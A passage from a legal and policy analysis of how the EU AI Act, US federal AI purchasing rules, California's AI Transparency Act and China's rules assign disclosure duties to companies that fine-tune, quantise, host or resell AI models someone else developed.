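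If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for an original model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ operations for one without.

Who makes the change also matters. If the developer quantises its own model, or has someone else do it for them, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the developer must keep its documentation up to date. A host that quantises the same weights on its own initiative is a separate modifier. The Commission assesses case by case how to treat customers who fine-tune a closed model through the developer's endpoint without holding the weights, and it considers control over the weights a potentially important factor.

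### A worked example

For many large language models, the Commission accepts the approximation

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights. The 6 arises because each token costs about two operations per weight when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the weights.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The table compares several changes.

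| Change to the model | Operations | Share of original | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt or filter | 0 | 0% | No |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.007% | No |
| Fine-tuning on 80 billion tokens | 3.4 × 10²² | 0.5% | Only if nobody can estimate the original figure |
| Fine-tuning on just over 5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 33.3% | Yes |

The number of parameters is the same on both sides of the comparison, so anyone who retrains all the weights crosses the threshold after using a third as many tokens as the developer did. A fine-tuning job of a billion tokens is substantial, but it would have to be 5,000 times larger to reach the threshold. The Commission also allows compute to be calculated from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. With the figures it assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip,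 the billion-token job would take eight chips about 30 hours, and reaching the threshold would take 1,000 chips about seven weeks.

The row for 80 billion tokens shows the effect of the fallback. This model is below 10²⁵ operations, so if it has no systemic risk, the fallback line is 3.3 × 10²², 63 times lower than the real one. If a developer conceals its training figures, its customers can therefore become providers by using much less compute. But a modifier that knows the parameter and token counts can estimate the training compute itself, and the estimate only needs to be accurate to within 30 percent.

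Plain quantisation involves no training, so it also adds no compute towards the one-third threshold. Merging needs no new training either, but the Commission includes the compute used to produce the merged weights in a model's cumulative total. The guidelines do not explain whether someone who merges two developers' models must count the compute used for one of them towards the threshold.

If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it has probably become the provider of a general-purpose model, which is rare for a company that modifies someone else's model. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5. If so, Cursor's own share was about three times the original, or nine times the threshold. The figure may not be fully comparable, because for models without systemic risk the Commission counts only computing that directly contributes to updating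 the weights, and reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing to generate attempts. Cursor would have difficulty arguing that a model specialised in code is too narrow to be general-purpose, because the Commission counts code as text and its examples of narrow models are ones that transcribe speech or play chess.

### What the modifier and the developer owe

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties. It must keep technical documentation that the authorities can ask to see, and give information to companies that intend to build the model into AI systems. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content.

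A modifier that has become a provider has these duties only for the modification. Its documentation describes the change, and its copyright policy and public summary cover only the data used to make it. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

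Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify, a modifier must publish the weights and charge nothing for the model. A fine-tuner that offers its model only through its own paid service does not qualify.

Developers must give downstream companies enough information to have "a good understanding" of what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties. The European Commission lists the required contents in its answers to common questions about the guidelines. They include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, integration requirements, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers must supply this information without waiting for a request, though they may protect trade secrets.

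The information describes the model as the developer made it. If a host sells a four-bit copy, an integrator can receive accurate documentation from the developer for a model it is not using. Since 31 July 2026, integrators have been able to complain to the Commission about breaches of these duties through a form described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The form covers only providers of general-purpose models, so an integrator can use it against a developer that withholds documentation, but not against a host whose changes fall below the threshold for becoming a provider.

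The duties for models have applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to meet them for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Heaton (2026), in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*, reports that the Commission sent model providers its first requests for information later that month, covering security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

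### Whether compute is the right measure

The amount of compute a modifier uses can be a poor guide to how much the model changed. In the pilot for the test of 20 relays, Claude Opus 5 got far fewer questions right when told to refuse if unsure. In the audit of shadow APIs, Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly on medical questions, perhaps because the resellers had cut its reasoning short. Neither comparison proves the suspected cause. But adding an instruction and shortening reasoning use no training compute, so a compute-based indicator would miss both changes, however much damage they did.

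The Commission argues that a model modified with this much compute can be expected to differ significantly from the original. This supports including changes above the threshold, but it does not show that changes below it are minor. The Commission's main reason for leaving those out is the burden on modifiers. In its answers to common questions, it describes the threshold as high and says that it lets "the vast majority of developers" build on existing models without excessive regulation. Compute is also easy to estimate in advance, whereas a company can measure a change in capability only by testing, and test results are noisy and go out of date.

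The compliance burden is a good reason not to make every small fine-tuner write a copyright policy and appoint a representative, but a much weaker reason not to require a short statement of what changed. The Commission already limits a modifier's documentation to the modification, and a host that has reduced a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 could report that in one line.

The Act still covers small changes to the most advanced models, though indirectly. One reason the Commission holds those who make large changes responsible is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, such as a brief fine-tuning run that removes safety training, and account for them in its risk assessment. Making the original provider responsible for this risk does not ensure that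 customers learn that the model they are using has lost its safety training.

Under the guidelines, the one-third compute threshold is only an indicator, and the test is whether the change was significant. A short fine-tuning run that removed an advanced model's safeguards might meet that test with a tiny fraction of the compute. The Commission's answers to common questions make that reading harder to support, because they limit provider status to exceptional cases and equate those with modifications above one third. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so an intermediary well below the threshold has little reason to expect action over the model. Liability for harm is a separate matter under the Product Liability Directive.

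### What the builder of a system must disclose

An intermediary whose change is too small to make it the provider of a model can still be the provider of an AI system. The fictional letting agency is one, because it assembled a chatbot and put it into service under its own name. If it had bought a finished chatbot and run it under the supplier's name, it would normally be a "deployer", an organisation that uses a system under its own authority.

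Article 50 has imposed transparency duties on providers and deployers since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the provider of a system that converses directly with people must ensure that they know from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the system generates text, images, audio or video, the provider must also mark its outputs so that software can recognise them as artificial, with exceptions for source code and some other outputs. Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review. They must also tell people when they use systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

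None of these duties requires anyone to disclose which model is answering or how it has been changed. The tenant who asks about a deposit must be told that the assistant is an AI, but not that it has been instructed to recommend the agency's own mediator or that the host is running quantised weights. A fine-tuner that adapted the model to housing law with a billion tokens has no duties under Article 53 either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) clarify the scope of Article 50 but cannot add duties to it.

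### The separate rule for high-risk systems

The Act is stricter with high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain products, and systems for sensitive purposes listed in its Annex III, such as sorting job applications. Here compute plays no part in deciding who is responsible. The European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out three ways in which a distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider:

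- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect whether the system still meets those requirements, or change the purpose the provider assessed it for. Accuracy is one of the requirements, so quantising the model inside a high-risk system could be a substantial modification if it made the answers noticeably worse.

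A system prompt can also make an intermediary a provider. If a company instructs a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, it has changed the chatbot's purpose and may have become the provider of a high-risk system, without training anything. The same prompt would not meet the one-third test. Article 25 is based on what a change does to a system in use, which makes it a much better template for a disclosure duty, but it protects only people affected by high-risk uses.

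Once an intermediary becomes the provider of an altered system, the original provider no longer has that role. It must still give the new provider technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25(4) comes closest to making a host disclose its changes. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A host that supplies the model for a recruitment system is one such supplier. Its customer could hardly document the system's accuracy without knowing the weights' precision and which filters are in use, so the agreement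 ought to cover both. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Act does not explain how a company that downloads open weights should obtain a written agreement from their developer.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed and postponed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, strengthened Article 25 but delayed it. It added the list of what the original provider must hand over and made the rule on written agreements expressly cover suppliers of AI models. It also made breaches of either duty punishable by the same level of fine as breaches of Article 50.

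Article 25 is in the Act's part on high-risk systems, most of which was due to apply in August 2026. The Omnibus postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption does not depend on who makes the change, so a significant redesign by an integrator could end it.

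The Omnibus did not change Article 53 or its dates. It extended the Article 50 deadline to start marking outputs by four months, to 2 December 2026, for providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026.

The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Article 25. Its May 2026 draft covers only which systems are high-risk and leaves the obligations for later, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 study by the think tank CERRE, describes the guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain as still in development. In the meantime, an intermediary that expects to alter a high-risk system can ask the original provider to include the planned changes in the initial conformity assessment. If the provider agrees and the system's purpose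 stays the same, making those changes later should not count as a substantial modification.

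## Meeting US federal purchasing rules as a reseller or integrator

Before buying a language model, a US federal agency can ask the seller about system prompts and filters, and it can make payment conditional on the answers. EU law seldom requires an intermediary to disclose either. Two documents matter most to a company that sells agencies a model it did not develop. Memorandum M-26-04, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, sets out what agencies ask before they buy. A contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing contracts for the government, sets out what the seller must do and report after winning the contract.

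### What agencies ask under M-26-04

OMB issued the memo on 11 December 2025 to carry out an executive order that President Trump had signed in July, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the models that agencies buy. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledging uncertainty, and it must be ideologically neutral. The memo, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), lists the documents that agencies should collect to check this. In every solicitation for a language model, the agency must request:

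- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises the training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be an ordinary inbox

Agencies must also ask about models inside larger software products, so integrators get these questions. A reseller can answer most of them by forwarding files, because the developer normally writes the use policy and the cards. Those answers could be true even if the reseller runs the model behind a filter that none of the files mention.

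An agency that wants to know more can make enhanced requests about system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the results of bias tests, any training that took place outside the United States, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. One item, "Third Party Modifications", applies only to vendors that are not the model's direct developer. The agency can ask them to disclose the additional controls they use to modify the model's output. OMB's examples are classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe), system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters.

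This is more direct than anything in the AI Act, but OMB leaves the request to the agency's discretion and wants enhanced requests to focus on matters directly relevant to the two principles. The item also covers only controls the vendor itself applies. If a reseller buys from a host that stores the weights in four bits, the reseller could reasonably answer that it has applied no such control, so an agency that cares about numerical precision should ask about it by name.

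OMB acknowledges that resellers and integrators may know little about a model because they depend on the developer's cooperation for information, and it asks agencies to take this into account. That may excuse a missing model card, but a reseller knows its own system prompt. OMB also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as weights. It does not specify whether a vendor must provide the full text of a prompt or may describe it.

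Agencies must include terms on compliance with the principles in every new solicitation or order for a language model. They should amend existing contracts where practicable, before extending them at the latest. They should also label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo does not apply to national security systems, or to AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

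### From the March draft to the final GSA clause

GSA released two public drafts of clause 552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulation. The March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" in general and held the contractor responsible for its "service providers". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that these included providers with which the contractor had no subcontract and whose models it did not control.

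*GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have certified that its AI supplier complied with every provision, although its only agreement with that supplier was a set of non-negotiable click-through terms. The draft also banned foreign AI components, even open-source ones, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

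In June GSA published a second draft, which covered only large language models. It applied to all GSA contracts, whereas the first draft had applied only to Schedule contracts, the standing catalogues from which agencies order. The second draft divided the supply chain into four roles: developer, service provider, system integrator and system operator. Holland & Knight (2026) describe four flow-down clauses, which could apply to companies that were not party to the main contract. The draft replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize the use" of models that American companies develop and control. GSA also withdrew a licence that, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), would have let the government use a contractor's system for any lawful purpose.

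GSA issued the final text on 28 September 2026, after receiving more than 75 comments. It used a class deviation, which lets an agency change its purchasing rules before it completes formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers, who sign for the government, could use the clause immediately. They have had to use it in new solicitations since 19 October. They may also choose to add it to an existing contract, but GSA's general rules require "appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor should get something in return.

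The official text is in memo RGO-2026-01, which GSA updates without changing its number. The January edition, Koses's *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026), has no AI clause. GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison, so a contractor should keep a dated copy of the edition that its contract incorporates.

### Vetting subcontractors and passing the clause on

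The final clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. Such products include chatbots, agents and AI-enabled document tools. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause is automatically deleted from the contract if the contractor uses the model only in its own internal systems. Where the clause applies, it overrides the contractor's conflicting terms of service.

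GSA dropped the four roles from the final clause. The clause defines a subcontractor as any supplier, distributor, vendor or other firm that provides goods or services in connection with the contract and "processes, transmits, or handles" government data. The contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model that processes that data.

A host that runs the model for an agency clearly falls under this rule. A router meets the definition of a subcontractor because it transmits every prompt, although it could argue that forwarding requests is not deploying or operating a model. Relying on that argument would be risky for the contractor.

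The contractor must make its best efforts at due diligence both before choosing a subcontractor and while overseeing it. To demonstrate compliance, it needs the flow-down terms, written assurances from its subcontractors and a record of its checks. Where compliance depends on how someone configures the model, the contractor must also provide guidance, documentation and technical capability. For example, if an agency can switch off a filter needed to meet the clause's requirements, the reseller should explain what the switch does.

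### Reporting a violation within 72 hours

If someone materially violates the clause, the contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours. The clause mainly protects government data, so many such violations will concern who can see the data. For example, hosting, support and security companies may access the data only as needed to perform the contract. A host that gave an outside company access to an agency's prompts for some other purpose would probably be committing a reportable violation.

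Wiley describes the deadline as 72 hours "of a material violation", which suggests that the period starts when the violation happens, not when it is discovered. A reseller may learn of a host's violation days later, so it should check the clause for when the 72 hours start and require its host to report violations in less time than the clause allows.

### Giving notice of a harmful change within seven days

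The duty closest to a general disclosure rule for intermediaries is to report changes in the model's behaviour. The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of any material change that materially increases bias in the outputs, reduces safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, makes the outputs less truthful or worsens performance. The technology writer Zava (2026) adds in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the negative effects found.

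The notice deadline depends on a change's effects, so unlike the EU's compute threshold, it can apply to changes that involve no training. A new system prompt, a looser filter or a switch to four-bit weights requires notice if it makes the model materially worse in one of the listed ways.

However, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, as Zava points out, so an agency may use the altered model before learning of the change. A contractor that rarely tests its service will also identify few harmful changes. The summaries of the clause do not mention a fixed testing schedule, so an agency may want to put one in the contract.

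The notice is also limited to changes made after the contract begins. If a reseller edits its system prompt in the sixth month to steer users towards its own paid services, it may have to report an increase in bias. If the instruction was there from the start, there is no change to report, and the agency may find out only by making the optional request under M-26-04.

### Replacement models, routing records and government tests

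Zava reports further duties that help an agency check a contractor's account. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one. If another company decides to retire the model, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and use its best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available.

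For systems that act in several steps, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps, including decisions about which model received a request. This would be useful when a router chooses the model, but the requirement covers only functions that the system performs and records, so a contractor could have little to report about a router that keeps no log.

The government can also run automated tests on the system as the contractor has configured it for government users, so the tests cover the reseller's prompt and filter as well as the model. The contractor must use its best efforts to supply the tools and interfaces for these tests. The government may suspend its use of the model at any time.

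### Fully open and open-weight models

The clause distinguishes fully open models from open-weight models, though people often call both "open". Anyone can inspect a fully open model's architecture, its weights, the code for training and running it, and the datasets used to train and test it. An open-weight model's weights are public, but its training code and data are not.

Contractors need not pass on the clause's terms about a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control if the model is fully open. The same exception covers open-source components, such as a freely licensed program that runs the model. Will reports that it does not cover open-weight models. GSA may have thought that buyers can check a fully open model for themselves but can learn little from weights alone about how the developer trained the model.

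A developer that only uploads weights never handles an agency's data, so it is not a subcontractor under the clause. In practice, the missing exception seems to affect the host. An American host would have to accept the foreign-control terms to run Alibaba's Qwen for an agency, but not to run a fully open model. A reseller should settle this with its host before bidding.

Agencies need not apply M-26-04 to a model they acquire under a free, open-source licence, though they should still check the model against the principles. This exemption depends on the licence, whether or not the training data is public. It fits an agency that downloads the weights itself. But an agency that pays a reseller for a hosted service is buying under a commercial contract, so the reseller should not count on the exemption.

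### Industry's objections and GSA's answers

The hardest objection concerned developers who had signed no contract. A developer that publishes weights may not know that a reseller has put them into a government product, and no contract requires it to report violations. PSC (2026), the Professional Services Council, called the June draft's flow-down duties unworkable for open-weight developers. ACT (2026), an association of app companies, wanted GSA to exclude open-source and open-weight developers who do not host services. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

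GSA largely adopted Nvidia's position. The final clause ties flow-down to government data, so developers who only publish weights are not covered. This helps the 200-person company in Baker Botts' example much less, because its supplier runs a closed model and processes government data. The company must still get the supplier to accept the clause, even if the supplier offers only click-through terms. "Best efforts" applies to vetting the supplier, and the contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause.

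BSA, a software trade association, had asked GSA to limit the clause to model developers, because most service providers would probably be unable to comply. For open-weight models, the final text instead binds the host and not the developer. This makes sense for a duty to report changes, because the host knows what it did to the weights and the developer usually does not. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors are integrators or users of a model and can answer only for what they control. GSA's switch to "best efforts" partly accommodates this.

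The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) complained in April that the March draft covered too many products and proposed leaving out incidental and supporting uses of AI. GSA now exempts a contractor's internal tools but expressly includes AI features in document and productivity software that the government buys.

GSA conceded less on other points. ACT wanted a risk-based standard in place of "material change", but the final clause still uses that term. PSC wanted GSA to phase the clause in, but new solicitations had to include it starting three weeks after publication. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) named Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies worried about the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The exception for open-source components addresses part of that worry, but not the part about open-weight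 models.

Most of the language on "unbiased AI principles" is gone, which pleased several commenters. In Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, says the change reflects "how unworkable this requirement is". If asked, contractors must still supply documentation and test methods related to the principles. The government can also test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, finds that phrase unclear.

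### A worked case

Suppose a reseller sells an agency a chatbot that answers staff questions about travel expenses. The agency orders it through a GSA contract that includes the final clause. The chatbot uses an open-weight model from an American developer, and a separate company hosts it. The reseller has written a system prompt and added a filter that blocks questions on other subjects. The table lists what the reseller has to provide.

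| When | What the reseller provides | How binding |
|---|---|---|
| Before the award | Use policy, model card, user guides and a contact for complaints | The agency must request them under M-26-04 |
| Before the award | An account of its system prompt, its filter and any fine-tuning | Only if the agency asks under M-26-04 |
| During the contract | Evidence that it vetted the host and passed on the clause, and guidance on configuration | GSA clause |
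| Within 72 hours | Notice of a material violation | GSA clause |
| Within 7 calendar days of identifying it | Notice of a material change that makes the model worse in a listed way | GSA clause |
| Within 5 business days of hearing from the host | Notice that the host is retiring the model | GSA clause |
| Before replacing the model by its own choice | Access to both models for 30 or 15 days | GSA clause, reasonable efforts |
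| When the government wants to test | Tools and interfaces for testing the live system | GSA clause, best efforts |
| At the end of the contract | Written record that it has deleted government data and custom work, including fine-tuned weights | GSA clause, unless the government directs otherwise in writing |

Suppose that on 1 March the host switches from 16-bit to 8-bit weights to save money. On 10 March the reseller runs its monthly test and finds that the chatbot answers 84 percent of the agency's sample questions correctly, down from 91. If the reseller judges the drop material, it must notify the agency by 17 March. The notice should identify the switch to 8-bit weights, give the host's reason, describe the test and report the lower score. The reseller can give the host's reason only if the host shares it, so their contract should require the host to announce such changes.

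The reseller's own adjustments need the same scrutiny. Loosening the filter could reduce a guardrail. Tightening it could degrade performance by blocking legitimate questions, such as one about medical costs on a work trip. Correcting a typo in the system prompt would normally need no notice.

If the host had used 8-bit weights from the start, the seven-day rule would not apply, and the reseller could leave the precision out of even a full list of its own controls. To find out, the agency would have to ask in the solicitation what precision the host uses and whether anyone has tested the model at that precision.

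## Meeting disclosure duties in California, China and South Korea

GSA's clause helps only government buyers. California, China and South Korea regulate AI services offered to the general public, and all three put duties on companies that did not develop the model they use. The duties mostly concern whether AI made a piece of content and which model a service runs on. None of the three laws has a general rule that an intermediary must describe what it changed.

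### Who must mark output in California

The California AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The legislature passed it in 2024 as SB 942, extended it in 2025 with AB 853 and rewrote much of it with SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026. Summaries written before then are wrong about who the Act covers and what happens when a licensee removes the marking.

Most duties fall on a "covered provider". AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) shows that the term used to mean producers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 deleted that threshold, and the final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. An integrator that builds an image generator on someone else's weights probably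 "produces" a system, however little it changed them, because the Act has nothing like the EU's compute threshold. A reseller that passes on an unchanged system can more plausibly argue that it is not a producer.

A covered provider must put a latent disclosure, a hidden machine-readable record, into the images, video and audio that its system creates or alters. The record gives the covered provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as that is technically feasible. The covered provider must also offer a free tool that reads these records, or direct users to someone else's. The marking requirement does not cover text, so it would not apply to the replies of the letting agency's chatbot.

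The record identifies the finished system, not the model inside it. If an integrator fine-tunes an open-weight image model and sells it under a new name, the record can give only the new name. Someone who checks a picture learns whose product made it, but not that an intermediary altered the model. The EU's marking rules are similar. According to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the group that drafted those rules said the Act had helped shape them.

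### When a licensee removes the marking

A developer that licenses its model loses direct control of the marking, so the Act has always had a rule for licensees. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the original version made the developer require each licensee, by contract, to keep the system able to mark its output. If the developer learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence. SB 1000 replaced this with a procedure based on notices.

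| | Before SB 1000 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When granting a licence | The contract must require the licensee to keep the marking | The developer must inform the licensee of its duties under the Act |
| When the developer knows that a licensee broke the marking | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Within 72 hours, either end the licensee's authorisation or send it a notice |
| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system after revocation | After a notice, repair the system or stop using and offering it, and report back within 96 hours |
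| If the licensee does neither | Officials can seek an injunction | The developer must report it to the Attorney General |

Suppose a developer learns at noon on 4 January that a named licensee has stripped the marking. The developer has until noon on 7 January to act. If it sends a notice right at that deadline, the licensee has until noon on 11 January to reply, a week after the discovery. If no reply comes, the developer must report the licensee, though the Act sets no deadline for the report.

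The procedure starts only if the developer knows about the change and can identify the licensee. Developers need not monitor or investigate what licensees do, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The procedure therefore cannot be used against an anonymous account that uploads a stripped copy, and a developer that never checks will rarely have to act.

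Whether a developer ends the authorisation or sends a notice also affects whether the state gets involved. An earlier draft expressly ordered a licensee to stop once the developer had terminated its authorisation. In the final text, the order to repair or stop and the report to the Attorney General apply only to a licensee that receives a notice. A developer that wants the state involved should therefore send the notice, because one that only terminates would have to enforce the termination itself, through contract or copyright law.

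SB 1000 also removed the clause on injunctions against licensees. A licensee that ignores a notice still faces the Act's general civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, which the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can seek in court.

### Why the legislature dropped mandatory termination

Until late in the legislative process, SB 1000 would have required developers to terminate licences. GitHub, which hosts software projects, opposed this along with Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, so a developer that had used one could not comply. They proposed that developers instead notify downstream users in their documentation.

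In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, the free-software advocate Kühn (2026) called this misdirection. He argued that no widely used generative AI system is open source. Permissive licences let distributors add their own terms, and the GPL, which requires modified versions to stay open, already ends automatically for anyone who violates it.

As Kühn points out, a developer could have added a termination clause to a future release, but that would not have helped with weights already published under terms the developer cannot withdraw. Black Forest Labs has released image-model weights under the permissive Apache licence, so the conflict was not purely hypothetical.

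WITNESS (2026), a group that helps people document human rights abuses, supported mandatory termination for a different reason. In its experience, marking mostly disappears downstream, after a licensee strips it or an intermediary reprocesses the file. It called termination the only tool available against a licensee that drops the disclosures. That argument is weaker under SB 1000 because, without the user threshold, a licensee that alters a system and offers it to the public will often be a covered provider too. Officials can then sue it directly, though neither a lawsuit nor termination works against someone who can't be identified.

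TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the bill made developers police their customers. The final text partly addresses this complaint. Developers must still pass on what they know, but the Attorney General decides whether to pursue a licensee that ignores a notice.

### What "knowingly" asks of a download site

From 1 January 2027, a "GenAI hosting platform" may not knowingly make available a system that does not place the required disclosures. The Act defines the term as a website or application that offers the source code or weights of a generative AI system for download by Californians, whether or not it charges. There is no minimum size, so a university's mirror site meets the definition, as does Hugging Face. The rule is not aimed at hosts that run models and sell access.

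The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes an earlier, much broader version of the rule. That version covered sites that made a system available for use, which would have included hosts, and it applied whether or not the site knew of the defect. The same bill also banned tools designed mainly to remove disclosures, but that ban did not reach the final law. By September 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), the rule covered only downloads and contained the word "knowingly".

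Neither SB 1000 nor AB 2713, a companion law on large online platforms (CalMatters, 2026) signed the same day, changed this rule directly, but SB 1000 widened the range of models it covers. Download sites previously had to consider only models from the few developers with over a million users, but now they have to consider image, video and audio models from anyone whose system is publicly accessible in California.

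The Act does not define "knowingly". The legislature added the word to an earlier version of the bill, so a site probably does not have to test every upload. A site does know of a defect if one of its staff reads a model page that advertises the watermark's removal, or if the developer sends it evidence. It is less clear whether a site knows when a complaint sits unread or when a scan flags a model that nobody reviews. A site should not rely on the sentence that frees developers from monitoring, because that sentence covers only a developer's dealings with its licensees. A prudent site would publish an address for complaints, log when each one arrives, and record how it checked the model and what it decided.

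Two technical problems make even a careful check inconclusive. First, marking often happens in the program that runs an image model, not in the weights, so a file of weights may neither add a disclosure nor prevent one. It is unclear under the Act whether such a file counts as a system that fails to place disclosures. Second, anyone with the weights can train the marking away or delete the code that adds it, so a disclosure in an open-weight model can hardly be "extraordinarily difficult to remove". Read strictly, that requirement would make open-weight image models unlawful in California. More plausibly, the feasibility clause excuses the developer, since a rule about which weights a site may offer makes little sense if no weights can comply.

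It is also unclear how a court would count a download site's violations. Each day of noncompliance is a separate violation for covered providers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and similar devices. The Act does not list download sites there, so a court could count by model or by download.

Marks can also be lost without any change to the model. WITNESS explains that Content Credentials, the most widely used kind of signed record, are tied to the exact bytes of a file, so cropping or converting a picture breaks them. Software can write a new record that links to the old one, and WITNESS asked the legislature to require this, but the final text does not. An AI system that only crops, resizes or converts someone else's picture has no duty to mark the result. From January 2027, social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users may not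 knowingly strip a standard record, but smaller intermediaries have no such duty.

### China: registering an app and displaying its model

China's rules go further on one point by requiring an app to tell its users whose model it runs on. The basic regulation is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), usually translated as the Interim Measures for generative AI services. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. It does not cover companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public.

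Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people face stricter duties, and regulators can read this category broadly. The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that Article 17 requires these services to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

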